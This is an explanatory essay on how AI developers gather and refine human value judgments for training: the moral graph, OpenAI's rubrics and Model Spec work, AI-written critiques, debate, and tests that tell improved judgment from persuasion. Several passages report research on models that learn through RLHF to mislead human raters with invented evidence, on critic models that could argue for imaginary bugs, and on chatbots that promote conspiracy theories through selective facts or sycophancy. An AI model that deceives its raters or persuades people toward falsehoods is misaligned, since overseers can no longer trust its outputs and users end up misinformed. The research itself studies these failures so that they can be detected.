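The moral graph, by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, was designed to record which values people consider wiser. Five hundred Americans considered how a chatbot should respond to three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant to find the value behind their advice. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each vote for "wiser"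 adds an arrow between the two values, and the values with the most support through these arrows rank highest.

In the case of the colleague who took credit, one value might be standing up for yourself and another giving the colleague a way to back down. If most people think moving from the first to the second makes someone wiser, the arrow points to the second. About 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

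This design asks people to recognise wisdom in a story about someone else. They may well be good at that, but their votes don't show whether they would make the same move themselves after thinking about it. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants for their advice again at the end.

### OpenAI's rankings and criteria

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 contentious requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings.

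*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for which participants ranked answers and then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Each criterion was something a good answer might do, such as present arguments on both sides. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

Participants ranked the answers before considering the criteria. Asking them to rank the answers again at the end would have added about a minute per request and let OpenAI compare their rankings before and after. When 685 of the participants returned for a second study, they saw requests they had judged before, but only one of the three answers to each request was the same as in the first round, so nobody compared the same two answers twice.

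The published data show how much a ranking can depend on the criterion participants are given. Participants ranked the answers once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. In response to a request about whether people should stop eating beef, one answer defended beef as part of many cultures' heritage. One participant ranked that answer first by personal preference and last for the world. An ordinary preference label would have recorded only one of these judgments.

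OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged requests in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It also acknowledges that better methods would give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

### From a few opinions to thousands of labels

Even an excellent deliberative poll produces too few judgments to train a reward model directly. The comparison of Meta's polls covered 44 questions from 2023, while the two small reward models in the label-swapping experiment were trained on about 160,000 comparisons. The *Cicero* chats averaged almost four minutes each on the sentence task, and at that pace, arguing over 160,000 comparisons would take at least 10,000 hours.

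The judgments are also too general. According to Meta, majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as people knew about it. That helps with designing a chatbot's memory, but not with choosing between two pieces of advice about a colleague.

Some developers have people write or approve general principles and have an AI apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model reads two answers and a principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model learns from these choices as it would from human labels. A few dozen principles can produce as many labels as a company wants, but the model has to decide what the principle means in each case.

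To measure how well this kind of interpretation matched its participants' views, OpenAI had a language model use the Model Spec to rank the same answers that the participants ranked. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may come from what the ranking model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec's written rules. OpenAI had previously trained the model on data related to human preferences, and says this probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

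OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would address the disagreements. In one approach, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference that the automated approach missed.

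OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, so it doesn't know whether the participants would endorse them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The participants' judgments can therefore influence training, but only after a model or a researcher has interpreted them and OpenAI's internal reviewers have approved the result.

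A rubric, or list of criteria for answering one request, needs less interpretation. Hitzig and colleagues published rubrics for 986 requests, with about 15,000 criteria in total. In one request, a manager wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Some participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection, while others preferred a neutral tone that didn't scold the manager. Full rubrics keep conflicting criteria like these. Shorter versions usually have four compatible, highly rated criteria, so they tend to favour the majority's views.

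In the full version, an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable total. The weight of each criterion is:

weight = average rating × n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of people who rated the criterion. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +8, its weight is 8 × 2 = 16. If a participant writes a new criterion and rates it +10, its weight is 10, because nobody else saw it. One person's idea can therefore have more than half the weight of a criterion that 16 people support.

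To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores did better at predicting the group's overall ranking, matching about 75% of its pairwise comparisons, partly because individuals disagreed and no single score could match them all. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare versions of GPT-5, but a developer could also use them as rewards in training.

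Principles cover more requests than rubrics do, but are easier to misapply. Suppose six annotators discuss a request about a colleague who took credit for the user's work, and agree that a chatbot should suggest a private conversation before a public confrontation. A company could use this as a principle to label thousands of answers about conflicts at work, but the principle would favour the wrong answer for a user who has already tried three private conversations without success. The annotators would probably have made an exception for that user if someone had asked them. A rubric for the original request avoids this mistake because it applies only to that request, but the company would need another rubric for each new request.

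*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way to find such exceptions. Human experts examine the cases on which AI models disagree. The experts settle those cases, and their reasons go into the written instructions that the models follow when they label the rest. The task was to classify people's utterances, not to compare chatbot answers, but the same approach could send the case of the user with three failed conversations back to the annotators.

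The paper also suggests that the experts' original labels are not enough to reproduce the consensus they reach through discussion. In a preliminary test, two copies of GPT-4o each received one expert's original label and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' eventual consensus only about half the time. A company that wants an AI to apply what people decided after a discussion should therefore record the reasons that settled the discussion.

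## How do AI-written critiques and explanations change people's labels?

Besides applying people's judgments, an AI can help people make them. A model writes a critique of an answer, and an annotator reads both before labeling the answer. A model can critique every answer in a dataset, which is far cheaper than bringing people together to deliberate. The risk is that the labels end up reflecting the AI's opinions instead of the annotator's.

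The help can take several forms. An annotator who compares two pieces of advice for the user whose colleague took credit for their work might see:

- a critique that identifies a flaw she can check, such as that answer B recommends a private conversation although the user has already tried one
- an explanation that argues for a verdict, such as that A is better because directness earns respect
- a debate, in which one model argues for A and another argues for B

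She can check the flaw in B by rereading the user's message, but she can't check whether directness earns respect that way, so she has to rely on her own views or trust the AI. A debate gives her reasons to doubt both sides, but she still has to decide which one to believe.

### Finding flaws in summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. A typical critique was that a summary of a story's setting should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game. Annotators then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore.

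People had written some of the summaries to mislead and had recorded the flaw they hid in each one. Annotators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the flaws reported with AI help to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without it. Annotators were therefore almost as accurate with AI help, but they reported more flaws in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

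Critiques also lowered the average rating of AI-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of that drop was probably deserved, but a list of only faults would tend to lower ratings anyway. Showing annotators a critique of just one of two answers would therefore favor the other. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task based on comparing answers, but found it harder to work with and switched to listing flaws, so their main results don't show how critiques affect choices between two answers.

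OpenAI later tested critiques of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. Their model, CriticGPT, caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and pointed out trivial problems more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also included more false ones.

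Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but contained more false alarms. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own reviews, but were no more complete. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, which may be why they didn't find more problems than the model did.

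McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the contractors with critiques reviewed only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

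It is still unclear whether labels made with critiques produce a better chatbot. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases and add new ones, and that the new biases could make training worse if they affected the labels consistently. Testing this would have required training chatbots on labels made with and without critiques, which they considered too expensive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes critiques and debate, in production.

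### One adviser or two

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with advice from a single AI. People chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The AI advisers could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked the genuine quotations.

People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after advice from one AI and 88% after a debate. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. When people got a question wrong after its advice, it was usually because they had failed to make it reveal the key quotation, which the opposing AI in a debate has a reason to produce.

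In tests with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Arguing for the truth was easier than arguing against it, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters.

It is easy for debate to do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made a broader comparison across nine tasks, using language models instead of human judges. Debate again did better than the single adviser. But when the judges had access to the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judges answering alone. When a question depended on an article, judges did best by reading it themselves.

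Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, judges were much better at noticing when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat worse at recognising when it had chosen the right one.

Whether a single AI adviser or a debate produces more accurate labels depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that people with a single adviser are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, and that with a debate they are right 80% and 50% of the time. The single adviser then gives more accurate labels overall if the AI is right more than 75% of the time. But a company needs people most on the questions the AI gets wrong, and on those they are right more often with a debate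 (50% versus 20%), however accurate the AI is overall.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debates change judges' minds or whether judges already knew the answers. It recorded people's beliefs beforehand and found that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Its claim that the benefit carries over to related topics is much less well supported, because the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Weaker language models didn't improve comparably in most settings, so results from AI judges, including those of Kenton and colleagues, may be a poor guide to how people respond.

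### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's explanation help raters (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

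The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
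| The same, with a confidence score added | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| One-round debate | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong, so they produced no significant improvement overall. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A rater can learn from a relevant quotation even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The raters may also have ignored the debate.

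The advantage of quotations disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now made raters less accurate than having no help. A company would therefore have to keep testing its assistance, because help that is useful to new annotators can make experienced ones less accurate.

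### Gains that hide losses

The largest test with recent models produced a similar trade-off. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting deception, checking facts and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. In another, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

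Shi and colleagues took the most common answer from three people on each question. Without help, 62.5% of these answers were correct, compared with 61.7% when Sonnet suggested answers and 64.5% when Gemini divided up the task. Splitting the questions by whether the AI's own answer was right shows large changes in both directions, which mostly cancel out in the overall figures.

| Help, per 1,000 questions | Net move from wrong to right, where the AI was right | Net move from right to wrong, where the AI was wrong | Total correct |
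|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 48 | 56 | 625 → 617 |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 73 | 53 | 625 → 645 |

For example, Sonnet was wrong on 347 questions in every 1,000. People working alone got 36.7% of those right, while people who saw its suggestions got 20.6% right, or 56 fewer correct answers. Different people answered with and without help, so the table shows only net changes.

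These comparisons are between groups of raters, so they don't isolate the effect of the help. Sonnet and Gemini had no web search while helping, but the versions used to measure their own accuracy on two sets of factual questions did. The lack of search may help explain why accuracy on one of those sets fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's suggestions.

Still, people found Sonnet's mistakes convincing. Shi and colleagues showed its suggestions in random order and didn't reveal which was its top suggestion. In a lie-detection task, when the top suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion chose the right one. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time, since there were at most three suggestions.

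The labels that AI suggestions make worse matter more than the ones they improve if the company collecting them already has the AI's answers. The company pays people to catch the AI's errors, and they caught 71 of Sonnet's errors per 1,000 questions when they saw its suggestions, compared with 127 when they didn't. Adding more annotators wouldn't remove this bias because they share it.

### Labels that follow the suggestion

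People can be drawn towards an AI's view even when there is no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag quotations from community conversations with themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated against COVID-19. Some saw tags suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, a majority of five annotators applied 40% of the tags GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect.

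AI suggestions changed what someone would conclude from the labeled data. Annotators working alone tagged 4 of 200 quotations as being about basing decisions on data, while those who saw suggestions tagged 19. The annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better than it was. Researchers often measure a model by comparing its labels with people's, using a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Agreement between annotators rises too when they see the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators applied was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the software had already highlighted the tags.

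Paying annotators for accuracy may not make them correct more AI errors, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that performance-based pay had a negligible effect on corrections. In the same study, annotators who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors.

### Training can make mistakes more convincing

A chatbot's answer often contains its own explanation, and RLHF rewards explanations that people find convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

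Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people much more likely to approve wrong answers. Approval of wrong answers about texts rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chatbot comparisons. Approval of incorrect programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The trained models invented more plausible evidence, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the simple tests that people wrote. People used the full three minutes on the texts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they did not put in less effort.

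The programming experiment was less like ordinary RLHF because the reward came from passing two simple tests rather than from human labels. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how people check code. Models rewarded for being correct misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. Giving people more time to check answers might also have helped.

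Models trained to write critiques could learn to mislead the people who rate them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors rated highly, so it could have learned to describe imaginary bugs persuasively. Inserting known bugs into the code offered some protection, because contractors could check whether a critique had found the inserted bug.

### Keeping the annotator's judgment independent

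Quotations that annotators can check are the best-supported safeguard. They helped in Jain and colleagues' experiment without detectably misleading people, and Khan and colleagues consider verified evidence essential to their result. Without it, a debater could make up a different story to support the wrong answer. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted part of the code, which showed contractors where to look. But genuine quotations can still mislead, as the passages selected by Wen and colleagues' models did. Software can verify a quotation more easily than it can detect that an important one is missing.

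Another option is to record a label before the critique appears. The company then keeps an independent judgment and can count how many people switch in each direction. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project about what a text reveals about its speaker, showed people the model's labels only after they had given their own. Annotators could then use the model's labels to find clues they had missed, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The project did not test how much labeling first reduced the model's influence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced people's reliance on AI advice, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach further. As with the two-response method, people may stick to their first label to look consistent.

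Showing critiques of both answers would at least avoid putting only one at a disadvantage. The closest well-tested method is debate. Khan and colleagues found that it worked much better than a single adviser, but Jain and colleagues found no detectable effect. Neither experiment asked people which of two chatbot answers they preferred. Even with two critiques, an answer may lose to one with worse faults because its own are easier to describe.

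A company could also include occasional critiques that it knows are wrong, to measure how often annotators accept them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which twelve experts in Taiwan first scored teaching videos, then reviewed AI scores that included 26 planted errors. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

Planted errors may be better for measuring over-reliance than for reducing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who saw three AI errors at the start of the task did not form a strong, lasting impression that the AI was unreliable. A company that used planted critiques would also have to discard the labels those critiques influenced.

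### Critiques of value judgments

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which recruited judges with conflicting beliefs about COVID-19, used claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Without known answers, nobody can tell whether a change corrected a label or made it wrong. The tagging experiment shows that AI suggestions can change subjective labels a great deal, but not whether the new labels are better.

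Checkable quotations are also less useful for value judgments. In the case of the colleague who took credit, a quotation from the user's message can show that the user has already tried a private conversation, but not how much the colleague's embarrassment should count. An annotator might switch to B after reading a critique of A that dwells on the embarrassment, or to A after reading an equally accurate critique of B for letting the colleague get away with it.

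*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a similar problem when people review scientific papers with AI help. A detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence, but it influences which issues human reviewers pay attention to.

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is a strong reason to ask annotators about values and to be especially careful about showing them an AI's opinion first. But that doesn't mean annotators should see no critiques, because one who overlooked the colleague's embarrassment might be glad to have it pointed out.

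## When reflection changes a judgment, has it improved or been persuaded?

An annotator who switches from answer A to answer B after reading a critique may have noticed something she had missed, or the critique may just have been persuasive. Her new label looks the same either way. Asking her why she switched doesn't settle which of these happened, because people sometimes give confident reasons for choices they never made.

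Six tests could help to tell an improved judgment from a persuaded one:

- Accuracy: if the question has a right answer, do more people now give it?
- Knowledge: did people learn relevant facts?
- Order: do people reach the same judgment whichever side they hear first?
- Persistence: do they still hold the new judgment weeks later?
- Endorsement: do they stand by it once they know how the procedure influenced them?
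- Agreement: does a different procedure, run independently, lead to the same judgment?

A procedure that misleads people can pass any one of these tests, and a good procedure can fail several of them.

### The same method in both directions

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, responding to each person's own evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but hardly changed in a control group that chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. Two months later, the effect had not detectably faded. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims the AI made in sample conversations as true and the other as misleading.

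In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still show a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

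These conversations seem to have improved people's judgment, since they moved people towards the truth and the change lasted. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI can use the same method to move people away from the truth. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

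| Version of GPT-4o | Average change when it argued against the theory | Average change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary version | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to argue truthfully | −11.0 | +4.6 |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the method worked about as well for falsehood as for truth unless someone told the model to be truthful. There were some signs that truth had an advantage. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

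Accuracy is the best test when someone knows the right answer, but improving accuracy on some questions doesn't show that a procedure is safe to use on others. Suppose a company finds that AI critiques make annotators more accurate about medicine, and then uses critiques to help them judge advice about a colleague who took credit for the user's work. The medical results may show only that the AI's critiques are persuasive and that it is accurate about medicine. Its critiques would be just as persuasive on the question about the colleague, but nobody could check whether they were right.

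A partial remedy is to include questions that people already answer correctly and check whether the procedure changes those answers. The 2024 experiments did this by accident, because 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The AI did not detectably reduce these participants' belief, and its effect on them differed significantly from its effect on everyone else. But there were only about 25 of them.

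### Learning true facts and drawing false conclusions

People can also learn accurate information and end up with a worse judgment. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6% in conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points on average. Even without inventing evidence, the model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, which is known as paltering. A quiz on those facts would show that people had learned something, even though their judgment had worsened.

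People's sense of having learned something is no better a guide. In the experiment without safeguards, people rated from 1 to 10 how much new information the AI had given them. The average was 6.2 when it promoted the conspiracy theory and 5.1 when it argued against it. They also thought its arguments for the theory were stronger. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the AI that argued against conspiracies got slightly better ratings. The bias therefore doesn't always favour falsehood, but the ratings didn't reliably show which AI was telling the truth.

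Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied how persuasion relates to accuracy on a much larger scale. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, then used AI to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Human fact-checkers' ratings of a sample agreed closely with the AI's.

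The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Conversations averaged nine minutes, which left participants little time to check 25 claims.

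False claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a long list of claims impresses people whether or not the claims are true, and that models make more mistakes when they have to produce one. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since among models with the same further training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

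A company that wants to know whether an annotator has become better informed should test her on facts that favour each answer. If she switched to answer B and has learned only facts that favour B, she was given a one-sided case. Even a perfect score on both sets of facts wouldn't establish whether her judgment had improved, because a procedure can change how much weight she gives each fact without changing what she knows.

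### Judgments that last and judgments people stand by

A month after talking to GPT-4o about a political issue, people in the UK study kept 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so this shows the conversations had a lasting effect, not that they improved anyone's judgment. An improved judgment can also fade because people forget the arguments, as may have happened after America in One Room.

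Endorsement better distinguishes improvement from persuasion, because someone who has learned something should still believe it after finding out how they came to believe it. The 2026 conspiracy experiments came close to testing this. After GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation with the model corrected its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, which suggests that few people stood by what the AI had persuaded them to believe.

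But the disclosure and the correction came together, so it is unclear which one changed people's minds. The correction was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI, and people may have believed it for the same reasons they believed the first one. A cleaner experiment would tell a random half of people how the AI had been instructed, without correcting anything, and ask whether they stand by their new judgment.

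The test can also reject good influence. An annotator who reads "we chose this critique because it changes people's minds" may abandon a good judgment because the procedure sounds sinister. Learning only that an AI was involved may matter less. The 2024 participants knew they were talking to an AI, and *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that such conversations also reduce these beliefs in people who think they are talking to a human.

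A more serious problem is that a procedure can make people trust it. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 among people the AI had misled about a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. People whose trust in the AI has risen will probably be more willing to endorse how it influenced them, at least until someone tells them it lied.

Whether people would repeat a judgment in public may also be informative. In a fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used newer models and asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for one, the share rose by only about 9 points, although both models had increased private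 belief at least as much as they had reduced it. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. However, the posts were imaginary, and reluctance to publish can also reflect fear of voicing an unpopular opinion.

### Hearing the other side first

If the arguments themselves determine what an annotator concludes, the order in which she reads them shouldn't matter much. Suppose 800 annotators compare the two pieces of advice about the colleague, and 60% prefer A, which recommends speaking up at tomorrow's meeting. A random half then read the case for A, label the pair again, read the case for B, and label the pair a third time. The other half read the case for B first. Another 400 people label the pair three times without reading either case, and their support for A stays at 60%.

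The table shows four possible patterns, as the share of people who prefer A at each stage.

| Pattern | Case for A first | Case for B first | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same end point | 60% → 70% → 45% | 60% → 40% → 45% | The content of the two cases mattered and their order didn't |
| First case wins | 60% → 70% → 65% | 60% → 40% → 45% | People committed themselves early and discounted what came later |
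| Last case wins | 60% → 70% → 45% | 60% → 40% → 65% | People followed whatever they had read most recently |
| No change | 60% → 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% → 60% | People already knew the arguments, didn't care about them or didn't read them |

If annotators favour whichever case they read first, a reward model would learn a gap of +0.62 in favour of A from the half who read A's case first and a gap of −0.20 from the other half. The chatbot's training would then depend on the order in which annotators read two paragraphs. Mixing the two orders equally gives 55% for A, which cancels the order effect but doesn't make the average a considered view. The label annotators give between the two cases could itself cause the effect, because people may want to look consistent with it, so some annotators should skip that step.

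If people favor whichever case they read last, the company should ask them again a day later, when neither case is fresh. If their judgments don't change, a short quiz would show whether they had read the cases.

The "same end point" pattern is the most reassuring, but the procedure can still be misleading. Suppose the case for B falsely states that the user's employer forbids such complaints in meetings. Both groups could then end at 45% because they read the same falsehood. A second pair of cases, by different writers, might expose the problem. Guessing can also produce agreement. If tired annotators answer at random by the end, both groups will finish near 50%. Guessers are unlikely to give the same labels again, so a later retest would help identify them.

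Finding no order effect in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none. The margin of error on the difference between the two reading orders is about 7 percentage points with 400 people in each group, but about 20 points with 50 in each, so the smaller experiment could easily miss an order effect large enough to reverse the majority. Hiring 800 people to judge one pair of answers is impractical, but a company could spread the labels over many pairs and count how often people side with the case they read first.

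### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Independent procedures can check each other. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging a chatbot's influence by whether it changes opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll. The advantage is that people only have to agree on what a fair way of changing opinions looks like, not on which opinions are right.

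The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concern how chatbots should behave, and the rest cover taxes, benefits, voting and energy. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one of 12 topics before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and a control group chatted about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade participants, who were encouraged to use them as discussion partners. The average discussion lasted ten minutes.

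About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by 0.9 points out of 10 on average for the political questions and 1.3 for the chatbot questions, but they would have moved somewhat even if people had answered twice without a conversation.

The average shifts on the proposals correlated positively with the shifts in the earlier polls, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant correlation. This suggests that discussing the topic was responsible, though the travel group was only a third as large, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The 65 proposals also overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. Three of them, for instance, propose the same voting system for local, state and congressional elections.

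In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03). Opinions also became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after the conversations. The conversations may not have caused that increase, because it was not significantly different from the one in the travel group (p = 0.07).

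Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the parties didn't converge, though they didn't test this. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear challenges them less than a stranger who disagrees. Another possibility is that people in the polls moved closer together because they met one another, which a conversation with a chatbot can't reproduce.

Matching the direction of the polls therefore doesn't show that the chatbots improved judgment in the same way. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal, with averages of 7 and 3. After a poll, only the Republican average changes, rising to 5. After a chatbot conversation, only the Democratic average changes, rising to 9. Both raise the overall average by one point, but the gap between the parties shrinks from 4 points to 2 with the poll and grows to 6 with the chatbot. The benchmark's main measure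 would count the two results as a perfect match.

The two procedures may also share mistakes. Experts chose the arguments in the polls' briefings, and language models learned from a lot of text by similar experts. An argument missing from both the briefings and the models' output can't change anyone's mind in either procedure.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, so there is not yet evidence that the benchmark can distinguish better chatbots from worse ones. With only about 43 people per model discussing each topic, the experiment could have detected only large differences. Participants also rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the models were. GPT-5 scored significantly lower than other models on most of these measures, but it had about the same effect on opinion.

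### What happens if a company trains on changed minds

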